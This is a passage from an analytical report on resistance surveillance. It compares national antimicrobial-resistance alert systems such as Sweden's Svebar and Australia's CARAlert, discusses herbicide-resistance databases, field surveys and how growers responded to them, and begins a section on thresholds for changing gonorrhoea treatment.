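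Readers could easily draw too much from the linked data in Australia's periodic report. ACIPC's *New AURA report released*, a notice from the Australasian college for infection control, says that in 2024 prescriptions under the national subsidy scheme rose by 4.8% to 23.2 million and reports of critical resistance rose by 25.2%. These figures do not show that the first rise caused the second, because reports also increase when hospitals screen more patients, and many of them concern gonorrhoea and gut infections that travellers bring home. The edition covers 2022 to 2024 and came out in 2026, too late to help contain any of the cases in it.

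### Seven alert systems

Iera and colleagues found national early warning systems in seven of 72 high-income countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada's network is not fully national, since it routinely collects data from only three provinces, but it covers animals as well as people. The table compares five of the systems.

| System | What triggers an alert | When the alert goes out | Who receives it |
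|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: Svebar | A preset finding, such as *E. coli* resistant to carbapenems, or a preset trend | Daily | The laboratory and, for national alerts, the Public Health Agency |
| Australia: CARAlert | A resistance on a national list, once a confirming laboratory has verified it | Weekly | State and territory health authorities, the Australian Centre for Disease Control, confirming laboratories |
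| Japan: JANIS | A combination of species and resistance that is rare or has never been officially reported | One to two hours after a hospital submits its monthly data | The hospital that submitted the data |
| United States: Antimicrobial Resistance Laboratory Network | Unusual resistance found by a hospital or clinical laboratory | No published schedule | The health department, then CDC |
| United Kingdom: antimicrobial resistance alerts | A resistant strain that a standing committee considers a risk to public health | No published schedule | Microbiologists across the health service |

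Iera and colleagues could establish the timing of alerts only for Australia, Japan and Sweden. Japan's alerts appear to be the fastest, at one or two hours, but that time is counted from when the hospital submits its file. Because hospitals submit monthly, a result from the first day of a month may already be four weeks old when the computer checks it.

The American network, set up in 2016, passes isolates up a chain of laboratories. A hospital laboratory that finds unusual resistance notifies the health department, and a public health laboratory confirms the species and runs more tests. That laboratory then notifies CDC and, if necessary, sends the isolate to one of seven regional laboratories, which can pass it on to CDC. The network includes laboratories in all 50 states, so most isolates don't travel far for the first confirmation. CDC also advises hospitals on infection control and supports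 their response to outbreaks, so this is one of the few systems in which the same organisation confirms resistance and helps contain it.

The count of seven is probably too low. *Eight-year trends in the relative isolation frequency and antimicrobial susceptibility*, a study of Greek hospitals, describes an early warning system from the 2000s that isn't among the seven. Greek laboratories had to immediately report certain new or important resistances to the hospital's infection control committee and the national disease centre, and send the isolates to a reference laboratory. According to the study, this system led to the timely discovery of several carbapenem-destroying enzymes in Greece, although that is the judgement of people who worked with the country's surveillance data.

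Some countries have only regional alert systems. In *Early Warning Systems for Emerging Profiles of Antimicrobial Resistance in Italy*, Iera, Seghieri and colleagues (2023) surveyed Italy's 21 regions and autonomous provinces in 2022, when the country had no national system. Of the 20 that replied, nine had a regional system. Two of these reported in real time and one monthly. Three used paper forms for at least some reports, and only three had a dedicated computer platform for sharing data. The regions didn't pass their alerts on nationally, so a hospital could admit a patient from another region without knowing that a new resistance was spreading in that region.

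### Sweden: every culture, every night

Svebar began in 2015 and receives data from 22 laboratories, which take part voluntarily. Every night, each laboratory's computer automatically sends a file with all culture findings from the past 14 days, so staff do not have to decide which results are worth reporting.

The files overlap, so Svebar receives the same finding on many nights in a row. It keeps the finding in short-term storage for 13 days and then moves the latest version to long-term storage. By then the laboratory has usually been able to finish or correct its work, so the long-term data are more reliable. The alert programme searches the short-term storage, where some results may still be wrong.

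The programme screens for both single serious findings, such as carbapenem-resistant *E. coli*, and trends, such as ampicillin resistance in more than 30% of *E. coli* isolates. A local alert goes only to the laboratory's contact person. A national alert also goes to the Public Health Agency, whose staff can discuss it with the laboratory before anyone takes further action.

Trend alerts are prone to false alarms when a laboratory tests few isolates. If 27% of *E. coli* are truly resistant to ampicillin, a laboratory that tests 100 isolates in a given period will find more than 30% resistant about one time in five by chance. With 1,000 isolates, this happens less than 2% of the time. If all laboratories had the same threshold, the smallest ones would therefore trigger most of the false alarms. The agency could use a higher threshold or a longer period for small laboratories, but either change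 would delay a genuine alert.

### Australia: confirmation first

CARAlert, which began in 2016, reports only resistances on a fixed list, and only after a second laboratory has confirmed them. To be listed, a resistance must involve a priority organism, seriously threaten last-line drugs and tend to occur with resistance to other drug classes. It must also be absent from Australia or rare enough to contain, and no other national system can already be collecting timely data on it.

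The laboratory that first tests a patient's sample sends the isolate to one of 28 confirming laboratories if its staff suspect a listed resistance. The confirming laboratory returns its result to the first laboratory, which informs the doctor and the hospital. The confirming laboratory then enters the case in a secure web portal, generally within seven days of confirmation, and the system includes it in the next weekly email. The entry gives the patient's age range, sex and state but no identifying details. Authorised officials in the state health department can look up which public hospital treated the patient.

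The seven days are counted from confirmation, so a laboratory can meet this target even if the sample is already weeks old. In a hypothetical case, a patient gives a sample on day 0, and the first laboratory suspects carbapenem resistance on day 3. It sends the isolate to a second laboratory, which confirms the resistance on day 10. If the second laboratory takes the full seven days to submit the case and just misses a weekly email, the health authorities receive the alert on day 24, whereas Svebar could have sent one on day 4.

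The hospital in this example can act before the email arrives, since it could isolate the patient on suspicion on day 3 and hears from its own laboratory on day 10. The remaining delay matters more to other hospitals, particularly if the patient has since moved to one of them. If the number of carriers doubled every ten days, there would be four times as many on day 24 as on day 4.

### Speed against false alarms

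Confirmation takes time, but it removes false positives, which can outnumber real cases when a resistance is rare, so its value changes as the resistance spreads. Suppose a country's laboratories test 200,000 isolates a year, of which 40 carry a new resistance. If the routine test detects all 40 but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, a system that sent an alert for every flagged isolate would send 240 a year, of which 200 would be false. If a second test removed 99% of the errors, only 42 alerts would remain, 40 of them real.

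If the resistance became common enough that 2,000 isolates carried it, the same routine test would produce about 2,200 alerts, and 91% of them would be correct without confirmation. Confirmation therefore improves accuracy most when a resistance is new, which is also when a two-week delay does the most harm. A sensible compromise is to warn the hospital immediately, because isolating one patient for a few days is a small burden, and to wait for confirmation before warning the whole country. Sweden's two levels of alert could work this way, and hospitals in Australia can act on their own laboratory's suspicion.

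CARAlert also stopped accepting reports of daptomycin-nonsusceptible *S. aureus* in January 2023 because the tests for it were unreliable. It will reconsider when laboratories have better methods. The change distorted the comparison between annual totals. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *CARAlert annual report 2023* (2024) puts the rise in all reports at 85.8%, from 1,446 in 2022 to 2,686 in 2023, but the 2022 total includes 172 reports of the suspended resistance. Without those reports, and without four reports of a resistance added to the list in 2023, the total rose by about 110%.

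The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a system that warns a hospital when it admits a patient who has previously carried a resistant organism at another of the department's hospitals. This is easier than recognising a new resistance, since the computer only has to find an earlier test result. *Development and implementation of a nationwide multidrug-resistant organism tracking and alert system* reports that, for one group of carbapenem-resistant bacteria, the system found 96.3% of the cases and was right in 99.8% of those it flagged. In a trial at 24 sites, infection control staff gave feedback on 1,011 admissions. Staff had not known the patient's history in 338 of them, and in 271 they said they would not otherwise have found out. About a quarter of the alerts thus gave staff information they would have missed, which seems worthwhile for an automatic message, but the benefit depends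 on staff continuing to read alerts that are mostly redundant.

### Deciding what counts as unusual

With a fixed list, like Australia's, laboratories know exactly what to look for, but somebody has to update it. *Candida auris*, the fungus behind several of the GLASS-EAR reports, was causing international concern by 2017. Australia added it in July 2019, after a 2018 review, even though it wasn't on the national list of priority organisms and so didn't meet the first criterion.

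Japan's system compares each result with earlier results from the country's laboratories, so it can flag a combination that is not on any list. However, it can detect only new patterns of resistance. If a bacterium that already resists carbapenems acquires a different gene with the same effect, its test results look the same. In the British system, anyone can propose an alert, and a committee weighs the risk to public health. The committee can respond to a threat that no list or program covers, but the alert has to wait for its decision.

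A resistance that was unusual when a programme began may become common. Australian laboratories reported 829 cases of carbapenemase-producing Enterobacterales (CPE), gut bacteria whose enzymes break down carbapenem antibiotics, in 2022 and 1,708 in 2025. Some cases were found by screening healthy carriers, so more screening may explain part of the rise. CPE now make up nearly half of all reports to the Australian system, which is meant to track resistances that are rare or absent.

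CARAlert received 3,737 reports in 2025, about 72 a week. The weekly email leaves out one of the most common types, gonorrhoea with low-level resistance to azithromycin, which accounted for 1,257 reports. The emails therefore cover an average of about 48 reports a week, of which 33 are CPE. They also included the year's only case of *S. aureus* with reduced susceptibility to vancomycin and its only case of transmissible resistance to colistin, a last-resort drug. An official skimming a long list of familiar results could easily overlook such a case.

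Leaving out a common resistance makes the email easier to read, but its readers can then miss a large change in that resistance. Reports of low-level azithromycin resistance, for example, rose elevenfold between 2022 and 2025. To see this, officials had to check the portal, the annual reports or, since June 2025, a public dashboard.

A better solution might be to let the definition of "unusual" vary by place. New South Wales had 660 reports of CPE in 2025 and Tasmania had five. One more case is routine in New South Wales, but in Tasmania it might be the start of an outbreak that the state could still contain. The two-phase scheme that Morel and colleagues' panel proposed would put New South Wales in the routine monitoring phase and Tasmania in the early warning phase.

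An absence of reports is also hard to interpret. CARAlert received no reports of gentamicin-resistant gonorrhoea in 2023 or 2025. That is reassuring only if laboratories test for it, and CARAlert acknowledges that some may not routinely test for every resistance on the list. A programme could measure testing by asking each laboratory how many isolates it tested against each drug, including those with normal results.

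### Who acts, and whether the system works

Most of these systems deliver information without requiring anyone to respond. CARAlert's email can prompt a state health department to investigate, but the department's duties depend on state rules. Some states have made CPE and *Candida auris* notifiable by law or policy, and a few run their own monitoring systems. In Japan, the email goes to the hospital that supplied the data. The hospital can readily check for a typing error and isolate the patient, but it can't warn other hospitals as easily as a national agency could. Information on what happens after a report was available for six of the nine Italian regional systems, and in all six, reports were said to lead to local infection control measures.

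Iera and colleagues found a formal evaluation of the alert system in only one of the seven countries, Australia. The federal health department carried it out in 2022–23, following CDC's guidelines for evaluating surveillance. *Antimicrobial resistance and sexually transmissible infections* (Chew, 2024), a thesis written during a placement in that department, probably describes the same evaluation. Chew found CARAlert simple, stable and flexible, but had concerns about its timeliness, the depth of its data, its sensitivity (the share of real cases it captures) and how well its reports represent the country. These concerns cast doubt on the system's overall usefulness, and Chew recommended reviewing its purpose.

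That recommendation makes sense because CPE account for nearly half of the reports. If CARAlert is meant to catch the first few cases of a new resistance, it needs a shorter list and faster reports. Speed matters less if it is meant to track the spread of CPE, but it would then need data on how many patients hospitals tested, because case counts can rise with more screening as well as with more resistance.

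Elsewhere there is even less evidence of how well alert systems work. Eight of the nine Italian regional systems had no performance evaluation, and no details were given of the ninth's. A basic evaluation wouldn't be difficult. CARAlert already records when each specimen was taken, so evaluators could calculate the full delay from then to the email that first listed the case. They could estimate sensitivity by searching the records of a sample of laboratories for resistances that should have been reported and counting how many were.

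Funding may also affect how many cases a system finds. In Australia's CARAlert system, the states and territories pay to confirm isolates and submit data, while the federal government funds the central system. A state therefore pays more when it finds more resistant isolates. Laboratories take part voluntarily, and in 2025 five of the 28 confirming laboratories submitted no reports, perhaps only because they had nothing to confirm. The commission that runs CARAlert has been planning since 2023–24 to hand it over to the Australian Centre for Disease Control, which now also funds it.

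## Herbicide-resistance surveys and what growers did with them

Weed scientists rely on a global database of confirmed cases, which shows where a new kind of resistance has turned up, and on surveys of randomly chosen fields, which show how common the known kinds are. They mostly work without anything like CARAlert's weekly email. Most growers change their weed control only after resistance has appeared on their own land, wherever the warning comes from.

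### The database of confirmed cases

Ian Heap's database accepts a case only if it meets HRAC's criteria. The weed must once have been susceptible to the herbicide, and the researcher must identify it to species level and confirm the resistance with an accepted test, preferably a dose-response experiment. The trait must also be heritable, so researchers test plants grown from collected seed. Testing a second generation, from seed produced in the greenhouse, makes the result more conclusive. Plants bred or selected for tolerance don't count. The weed must also cause the farmer a problem at the herbicide's recommended dose.

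These rules make the entries trustworthy but delay them. A population that is becoming harder to kill doesn't qualify while the recommended dose still controls it, so every case in the database started as a weed problem on a farm.

The database counts unique cases, each of which is one weed species combined with one site of action, the process in the plant that the herbicide disrupts. For example, wild oat in Manitoba that resists five groups of herbicides represents five cases, according to *Herbicide-resistant weeds*, an article in the Canadian farming magazine Top Crop Manager. On 10 June 2026, the *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database* (Heap, 2026) listed 548 cases in 275 species. Weeds had evolved resistance to 21 of the 31 known sites of action, and 76 countries had reported at least one case. *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (Heap, 2014) put the total at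 404 in late 2013, so it has grown by about 12 cases a year.

That growth is a poor measure of how much farmland has resistant weeds. Each combination of species and site of action is counted once, when a researcher first confirms it, even if it later spreads to a million hectares. The total also can't fall, even if growers eliminate the weed from every field where it occurred. Singerman and Lence (2024) point out in *Argentinean Farmers' Attitudes Toward Collective Management of Herbicide Resistance* that the United States and Argentina had each documented 18 cases of weeds resistant to glyphosate by 2023. (Glyphosate, the herbicide in Roundup, kills most plants.) The two countries don't necessarily have the same share of infested land.

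The count also depends on who is looking. More than a third of the resistant weeds known in 2011 were in the United States, which has a lot of cropland but also many weed scientists. Australia's national list relies on people reporting suspected cases to one professor, Christopher Preston at the University of Adelaide. CropLife Australia's *Herbicide resistant weeds* (2026) uses his register and adds four species for 2026, including wild vetch and burr medic. If fewer people reported cases to him, the list would grow more slowly even with no change in the fields.

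Readers can also misinterpret the database's chart of species that resist several kinds of herbicide. Heap (2026), in *International Survey of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds*, warns that the chart combines all the resistance recorded for a species worldwide. A species listed with resistance to six sites of action may include no single plant that resists more than two.

The database is still the best place to learn of new resistance. An agronomist who sees that a weed has become resistant in the next state knows to suspect resistance when a spray fails locally. Finding out how likely resistance is in a given district requires sampling fields where nobody has complained.

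### Random surveys in Australia

Australia has surveyed its grain fields more thoroughly than almost any other country. *Increasing the value and efficiency of herbicide resistance surveys* (Squires, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) counts three rounds in 15 years, each covering more than 2,900 randomly chosen fields. Those rounds pooled regional work. *National survey quantifies herbicide resistance in key weeds*, a page from the Australian grower advice programme WeedSmart, reports that the 2020 survey was the first that researchers coordinated nationally with the same procedures everywhere. The Grains Research and Development Corporation now pays for a survey every four years.

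Four teams shared the 2020 survey. They visited 2,588 paddocks across the cropping regions shortly before harvest, when the weeds that had survived the season's spraying carried ripe seed. They collected more than 3,500 samples of ryegrass, wild oats, wild radish and other weeds. Back at their institutes, they grew seedlings from each sample, sprayed them with the herbicides of interest, and classed the population as resistant, developing resistance or susceptible. They reported the results by region, by state and nationally. Squires and colleagues consider this kind of seedling test the most reliable for surveys, although it is slow. They suggest that satellite images could help plan the collecting trips and that software could score photographs of the sprayed seedlings.

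The table gives some of the national results for 2020.

| Weed | Herbicide | Resistant populations | Populations developing resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual ryegrass | Glyphosate | 16% | 22% |
| Wild oats | "Fops" (a group of grass herbicides) | 16% | 15% |
| Brome grass | Sulfosulfuron | Almost 30% | 10% |
| Brome grass | Pyroxsulam | 37% | 16% |
| Barley grass | Sulfosulfuron | 4% | 3% |

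The teams didn't test ryegrass against the fops because earlier surveys had already found resistance in over 90% of samples. Only two ryegrass samples resisted paraquat, and none resisted any of three herbicides that growers apply before weeds emerge. Growers can use results like these to choose their next herbicide, which they couldn't do with a list of cases. In a separate survey of summer weeds in Queensland and northern New South Wales, 79–98% of the populations of three grasses resisted glyphosate.

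All these percentages refer to populations, and a resistant population can still consist mostly of susceptible plants. Suppose a population counts as resistant when at least 20% of its seedlings survive. If 16% of populations just meet that threshold and the rest have no resistant plants, only about 3% of all the plants are resistant. The percentage of populations shows growers how many of them have a problem, but it isn't directly comparable to the percentage of resistant isolates in a hospital.

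The most important change between rounds was the rise in glyphosate resistance in ryegrass, from 4% of populations in 2013–17 to 16% in 2020. The earlier rounds lacked the standard national procedures, so differences in method could explain some of the increase. A fourfold rise is probably too large to be explained by method alone, particularly as resistance to several other herbicides also increased while resistance to trifluralin seemed fairly stable. The rise would not have changed the database's count of unique cases, because researchers had confirmed glyphosate resistance in this species in the 1990s.

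In 2024 the teams collected almost 4,000 more samples from 2,061 paddocks, which they expect to finish testing in 2027. If the odds of glyphosate resistance kept rising after 2020 at the same rate as before, about 39% of ryegrass populations were resistant in 2024, and about 60% will be when the testing ends. The 2024 estimate is plausible, since 38% of populations were resistant or developing resistance in 2020. Growers may therefore be basing decisions on a resistance figure that is less than half the current one.

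### What New Zealand had not noticed

In forty years, New Zealand researchers had documented resistance in only 13 kinds of weed. Nobody knew how many farms were affected, and the country had no standard procedure for reporting a suspected case. Growers complained to the companies that had sold them the herbicide, and those companies rarely published what they learned. Some weed scientists suspected that resistance was going unreported, though the low count could also have meant that it was a minor problem.

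The survey of 87 randomly chosen wheat and barley farms, described earlier, found weeds that survived a recommended dose on 42 of them, or 48%. With so few farms, the true figure could be from about 38% to 59%, and the small samples make it more likely to be above 48% than below. The survey also documented the country's first cases of resistance in two grass species. It therefore detected new resistance as well as measuring prevalence, but only because there had been so little earlier monitoring in the country.

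Few countries do such surveys, mainly because of the cost. In New Zealand, sampling and testing take an estimated 7.4 hours of labour per farm and cost NZ$759. About 14,000 farms there have the kind of history that has led to resistance, and surveying a tenth of them would cost over NZ$1 million. No individual farmer would gain enough from a national estimate of resistance to pay for the survey.

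### Why the warning comes late

Herbicide-resistant weeds look like any others until someone sprays them. In teaching material on weed management, the University of Queensland contrasts them with the white-flowered plants that occasionally appear in Paterson's curse, a purple-flowered weed. The white plants are easy to spot in a large enough patch, but equally rare plants with a resistance gene are not. Even after spraying, a few survivors are weak evidence of resistance, because a clogged nozzle or rain can also leave some plants alive.

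A grower who suspects resistance usually has to wait for seed before testing. Michigan State University's *2026 Status of herbicide-resistant weeds in Michigan* (2026) calls for fully mature seed, which most annual weeds there carry from mid-September until the first frost, and sets a deadline of mid-November. A grower who sees survivors in early July therefore has to wait more than two months to send a sample. The greenhouse test takes another one to two months, so a sample that arrives at the deadline yields a result in December or January. That is in time to plan next year's spraying, but the survivors have dropped their seed by then unless the grower pulled them out without waiting for proof. Tests on living plants avoid much of this delay, and WeedSmart recommends sending plants for one soon after spraying.

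A field keeps producing resistant weeds from seed shed in earlier years, whereas a hospital ward may be free of a resistant infection once the patient recovers or leaves. In parts of Australia, running down the barley grass seed in the soil takes three to four years in which almost no plant may set seed, according to WeedSmart. A warning that arrives one season late can therefore mean several seasons of extra work for the grower.

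Older seed in the soil dilutes resistance while it is rising. If the grower then stops using the herbicide, newer, resistant seed in the soil slows the decline in resistance.

### Do growers notice only when a third of the weeds are resistant?

Advice to growers often says that nobody suspects resistance until about a third of the weeds have it. HRAC's figure, quoted at the start of this report, is 30–40%. Soybean Checkoff's *Weed resistance to herbicides*, a leaflet from an American growers' programme, puts it at about 30% and credits Mike Owen, a weed scientist at Iowa State University. Owen's experience gives his estimate some weight, but neither source gives data or describes a study that measured the share of resistant plants in fields when growers first became suspicious.

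The arithmetic of selection partly supports this. In the invented field at the start of the report, four successive sprayings would kill 95%, 93%, 68% and 11% of the weeds, and 29% of the plants would be resistant by the third spraying. No grower would notice the drop from 95% to 93%, but most would notice the drop to 68%. *History and Current Status*, a page from the seed company Pioneer, describes the same pattern, in which control typically falls from more than 90% to less than 50% in a single year.

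But in this example the grower notices at 29% because resistance jumped past 10% between sprayings, so the figure depends on the size of that jump as much as on how observant growers are. If dormant seed slowed the process so that the odds of resistance only tripled each year, the field might go from 5% to 14% to 32% resistant, and the kill from 90% to 82% to 64%. At 14%, survivors would have nearly doubled in a year, from 10 to 18 in every 100 weeds, and a grower who counted them would have reason to send in a sample.

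Resistant weeds also grow in patches around the parent plant. A grower may notice a patch where every weed survived when only 1% of the weeds across the field are resistant, or may miss it in a field of several hundred hectares. A third is therefore a reasonable guess for a field where resistance builds up quickly and evenly, but it isn't a measured threshold and is unsuitable for calculating how long resistance has been present. In principle, a better study could simply test a random sample of plants from each field on the day its owner first reports a problem.

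### Palmer amaranth in the southern United States

Palmer amaranth is a tall weed of cotton and soybean fields. A single female plant can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds, and the wind carries pollen, with any resistance genes in it, between fields. Glyphosate controlled the weed well, and from 1996 American farmers could buy crops engineered to survive glyphosate, so they could spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. These crops were partly a response to earlier resistance. *Reducing the Risks of Herbicide Resistance* (Norsworthy, Ward and colleagues, 2012) explains that weeds had been evolving resistance to two older groups of herbicides, and that glyphosate killed all of these weeds.

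The first warning about glyphosate in the United States was resistant horseweed, which researchers documented in Delaware in 2000 after only three years of continuous glyphosate use on soybeans. Farmers nevertheless kept switching to glyphosate-tolerant soybeans, which went from 7% of the American soybean area in 1996 to over 90% by 2007. In 2006, a team led by Stanley Culpepper reported resistant Palmer amaranth in Georgia, on land with four consecutive years of glyphosate use.

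Scientists can hardly be blamed for that date. They found the resistance within a few years of the practice that selected for it, published the result, and had already published on horseweed. The growers on whose land it emerged had little chance to prevent it, but others across the South had a public warning before the weed became a problem for them. Resistance spread despite the warning. In *Carrots and Sticks*, Barrett, Soteres and Shaw (2016) described glyphosate resistance as widespread in Palmer amaranth and two other weeds, and wrote that growers had lost a cheap way of controlling most weeds with one product.

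Norsworthy and colleagues cite an estimate that the resistant weed added $48 per hectare to the cost of growing cotton in Georgia and Arkansas. Resistant horseweed cost less, at about $28 per hectare of soybeans, but it also affected tillage. To protect their soil, many growers had stopped ploughing and relied on herbicides instead. Beckie (2006) reports in *Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* that when horseweed became hard to kill, the area of cotton under reduced tillage in the northern Mississippi Delta fell by about half.

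Growers changed what they sprayed, mostly by adding other herbicides after glyphosate had failed. Using several herbicides with different modes of action earlier would have delayed resistance, but a survey of more than 1,000 maize, cotton and soybean growers, published in 2009, found that this was one of their least adopted practices. Weeds have since evolved resistance to some of the added herbicides too. Glufosinate was one of the main replacements, and CropLife's *Restocking the Herbicides Toolbox* (2026), an article in an American trade magazine, reports that Palmer amaranth resistant to it was found in Missouri in 2023, and resistant waterhemp, a close relative, in three states by January 2026. The article's source works for a herbicide maker, which has an interest in selling alternatives, but the finds are specific enough to check.

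A series of meetings showed that growers could take resistance seriously and still change little. Between December 2016 and April 2017, weed scientists invited growers, retailers, advisers and others to seven half-day sessions around the country. Schroeder, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Wicked Herbicide-Resistance*, report that 95% of participants agreed that resistance was a problem, and 61% called it critical. Yet most felt they were managing it. They wanted new herbicides and no new regulation, and thought that education was needed mainly by people who hadn't attended. Only 180 of the 477 people who returned a form were farmers, and small farms were poorly represented. But the farmers' answers on whether resistance was a problem didn't differ significantly from everyone else's.

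So a lack of awareness wasn't what held growers back, at least by 2017. Little had changed by November 2025, when the Weed Science Society of America published its latest survey of weeds in broadleaf crops (WSSA, 2025). The worst weeds were much the same as in 2022, and one of the people who compiled the results said growers had relied on the same herbicides for years.

### Destroying weed seed at harvest in Australia

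Australian grain growers ran out of effective ryegrass herbicides sooner, and some began collecting or destroying the weed's seed at harvest, which works on resistant and susceptible plants alike. Ryegrass holds much of its seed on the stem until harvest. The harvester cuts the seed heads with the crop, separates the seed from the grain and blows it out of the back with the chaff, which spreads it over the field. A grower can instead catch the chaff in a cart, leave it in narrow rows and burn it, or feed it through a mill that crushes the seed. The best-known mill is the Harrington Seed Destructor, named after the Western Australian farmer who invented it.

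Beckie illustrates his definition of selection pressure with a herbicide that cuts the seed production of resistant plants by 42% and that of susceptible plants by 99%. The resistant plants still produce 58% of their normal seed and the susceptible ones 1%, so the herbicide favours resistance by a factor of 58. Now suppose the grower also destroys 57% of all the seed at harvest, the average effect that Western Australian growers expected from catching it. This leaves the resistant plants with 25% of their normal seed and the susceptible ones with 0.43%. The ratio is still 58, so the percentage of resistant plants rises as fast as before, but fewer than half as many resistant seeds reach the soil.

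A survey that measured only the percentage of resistant populations could therefore miss most of the benefit. Suppose a paddock goes from 10 ryegrass plants per square metre, 4% of them resistant, to one plant per square metre, 16% resistant. The resistant share has quadrupled, but the number of resistant plants has fallen from 4,000 to 1,600 per hectare. The 2024 Australian survey provides the first national data on weed density. Most species averaged well below one plant per square metre. Ryegrass was the exception, with more than ten plants per square metre in about a fifth of the fields where the teams collected it, and it dominated the crop in a third of those fields.

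Growers took up seed catching late, mostly after they already had resistance. In a survey of 132 Western Australian grain farmers in 2000, which Beckie cites, 10% of those with resistant weeds used it, compared with 2% of the others. That is about eight farmers and one, so the difference could be due to chance. But farmers with resistance used significantly more of the methods the survey asked about, an average of 8.4 compared with 6.6 for the others. The survey can't prove that resistance caused this difference, but it fits Beckie's conclusion that farmers usually diversify their weed control only after resistance has evolved.

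Many more Australian growers have adopted harvest methods since 2000, and the idea behind them, keeping viable weed seed out of the soil, has become central to advice on resistance. Beckie, Ashworth and Flower (2019), in *Herbicide Resistance Management*, describe it as the strategy that unifies recent developments in the field. The Australian response came as late as the American response to Palmer amaranth, but it may last longer because it doesn't depend on finding another herbicide that still works.

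Destroying weed seed at harvest could still fail in time. Norsworthy and colleagues mention that centuries of hand-weeding in Asian rice fields favoured barnyardgrass that looks like rice, because people left it in the ground. Seed destruction similarly favours ryegrass that sheds its seed early or grows too short for the harvester to cut. Testing only for herbicide resistance wouldn't detect this change, so somebody would also have to measure how much seed the weeds still hold at harvest.

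Differences between the countries also limit the comparison. *Herbicide Resistance* (2016), an article on policy in Australia, Europe and the United States, stresses that resistant weeds evolved under different farming conditions and institutions in each. In 2006, an American cotton grower could still expect another herbicide to work on Palmer amaranth, whereas several herbicides had already stopped working on ryegrass for many Australian growers.

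Growers acted early where it was easy to do so. By 1998, 85% of Australian farmers said they rotated herbicides with different sites of action, which Beckie attributes largely to container labels that identify each herbicide's site-of-action group. In western Canada, fewer than half said they did so in 1998, but by 2003 70% in Saskatchewan and 90% in Manitoba said they did. The true shares may be lower, because farmers were reporting on a practice they knew experts recommended.

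It is also uncertain how much rotation helps. In the only long-term field experiment that Beckie knew of, wild oat became resistant to the herbicide triallate after 18 years of annual use, but not on plots treated ten times over the same period. The breaks may have prevented resistance, or only delayed it, since those plots had received eight fewer applications. Even a delay is valuable to a grower, but it may not be worth the cost.

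### Why a grower may reasonably wait

Suppose preventing resistance costs a grower $20 per hectare each year and keeps a field susceptible for ten years instead of five. Resistance, once it arrives, adds $48 per hectare each year, the figure for Palmer amaranth in cotton. Over the ten years, the grower pays $200 per hectare for prevention and saves $240 in the second five. Because the savings come later, discounting at 8% a year reduces them to $130 in today's money and the cost to $134, so the grower would do slightly better by not paying for prevention yet.

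Precautions save a grower less if resistant pollen or seed may arrive from next door. If there is an even chance that this will happen and cancel the whole delay, the expected saving falls to $65. If all the neighbours also take precautions and together delay resistance until year 15, each grower pays $171 in today's money and saves $219. Each grower would therefore gain from taking precautions only if the neighbours took them too. Economists call this a public-good problem, and Singerman and Lence apply the term to the susceptibility of weeds.

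The actual costs vary from farm to farm, but growers and their advisers give similar reasons for not adopting preventive practices. *Economic Barriers to Herbicide-Resistance Management* cites a survey of crop consultants in four American states in which cost was a reason for not adopting 13 of 16 recommended practices. Norsworthy and colleagues add that prevention only reduces the risk of resistance, so a cautious grower may prefer the certainty of keeping the money. Beckie notes that experts recommend much the same measures before resistance appears as after. A grower who would have to rotate crops and herbicides either way has little reason to start early.

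Some growers also wait because they expect a new herbicide. That was sensible in the 1970s, when companies regularly introduced products with new sites of action, but by 2018 no such product had reached the market for more than 30 years, according to Schroeder and colleagues. Early experience with resistance may have encouraged the optimism. Resistance to the triazine herbicides appeared in 1968 and spread widely, but the resistant plants grew poorly and other products killed them easily. Shaner writes in a history of the subject that weed scientists assumed later cases would be the same and weren't much concerned.

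There is little evidence for another common and plausible explanation, that tenants have no reason to protect land they may not farm in five years. Singerman and Lence cite an analysis of American maize and soybean farms from 2010 to 2012 that found no statistically significant difference in herbicide use or weed management between rented and owned land.

The evidence on the neighbour problem is better. In an American survey cited by Singerman and Lence, over 90% of farmers were concerned about resistant weeds, but 59% thought community action had no better than an even chance of working. Singerman and Lence questioned 98 Argentine farmers in 2023, most of them with large farms, at meetings of an association that promotes farming without ploughing. Resistant weeds affected nearly half of their land. 95% said they would coordinate with neighbours, but 61% were quite or very concerned about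 having to trust the neighbours to do their part. That concern probably predicts their behaviour better than their stated willingness, because saying yes to a researcher didn't commit them to anything.

The steps these farmers had taken on their own against resistant weeds were less encouraging. 87% had switched to other herbicides or used more of them, and 31% had raised their dose of glyphosate. Either can save this year's crop, but both increase selection for resistance, which also harms neighbouring farms. Sixteen percent had gone back to ploughing, a practice their association exists to discourage.

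Joint action eradicated the boll weevil from much of the American cotton belt, through a well-coordinated campaign that covered whole areas. A voluntary programme against citrus greening, a disease of Florida's orange groves, failed largely because growers doubted that others would take part. Norsworthy and colleagues recommend paying growers for early action when it doesn't pay for itself, as governments already do for soil and water conservation.

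A published survey might also give growers a reason to expect their neighbours to act, which a private test can't. Singerman and Lence cite economics research on public signals, which affect behaviour partly because everyone knows that everyone else has seen them. When a laboratory tells one grower that a tenth of the local ryegrass is resistant, the neighbours may know nothing about it, but if the same figure appears in a regional report, each grower has some reason to expect the others to respond. Whether weed surveys have ever had this effect is unknown, and a report that appears three years after the seed was collected is poorly suited to producing it.

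## Gonorrhoea: surveillance tied to a rule for changing treatment

WHO has a rule for when countries should change their gonorrhoea treatment, whereas growers decide for themselves how to respond to herbicide surveys. WHO advises countries to use a first-line treatment that cures more than 95% of cases, and to change it once at least 5% of cases fail treatment or at least 5% of tested isolates are resistant, according to *Projecting the development of antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae*. Because the threshold is a number, anyone can compare the date resistance reached it with the date the treatment changed.

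Patients depend on the rule because clinics diagnose most of them with nucleic acid tests and normally treat them before any culture result arrives. National guidelines therefore determine which drug almost everyone receives, and those guidelines are based on surveillance.

The rule's two measures, resistance in tested isolates and treatment failure in patients, can point to different decisions. *Estimating the fitness cost and benefit of cefixime resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* (Whittles, White and Didelot, 2017) cites a Toronto study in which the antibiotic cefixime failed in 7 of 28 patients whose isolates had an MIC above 0.12 mg/L. At that failure rate, in a country with 5% resistance, cefixime would fail because of resistance in only about 1% of patients. Failures are also hard to count, because a clinician has to distinguish them from reinfection and from leftover DNA that still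 turns the test positive. The United States and England have relied mainly on tested isolates.

### Two sentinel programmes

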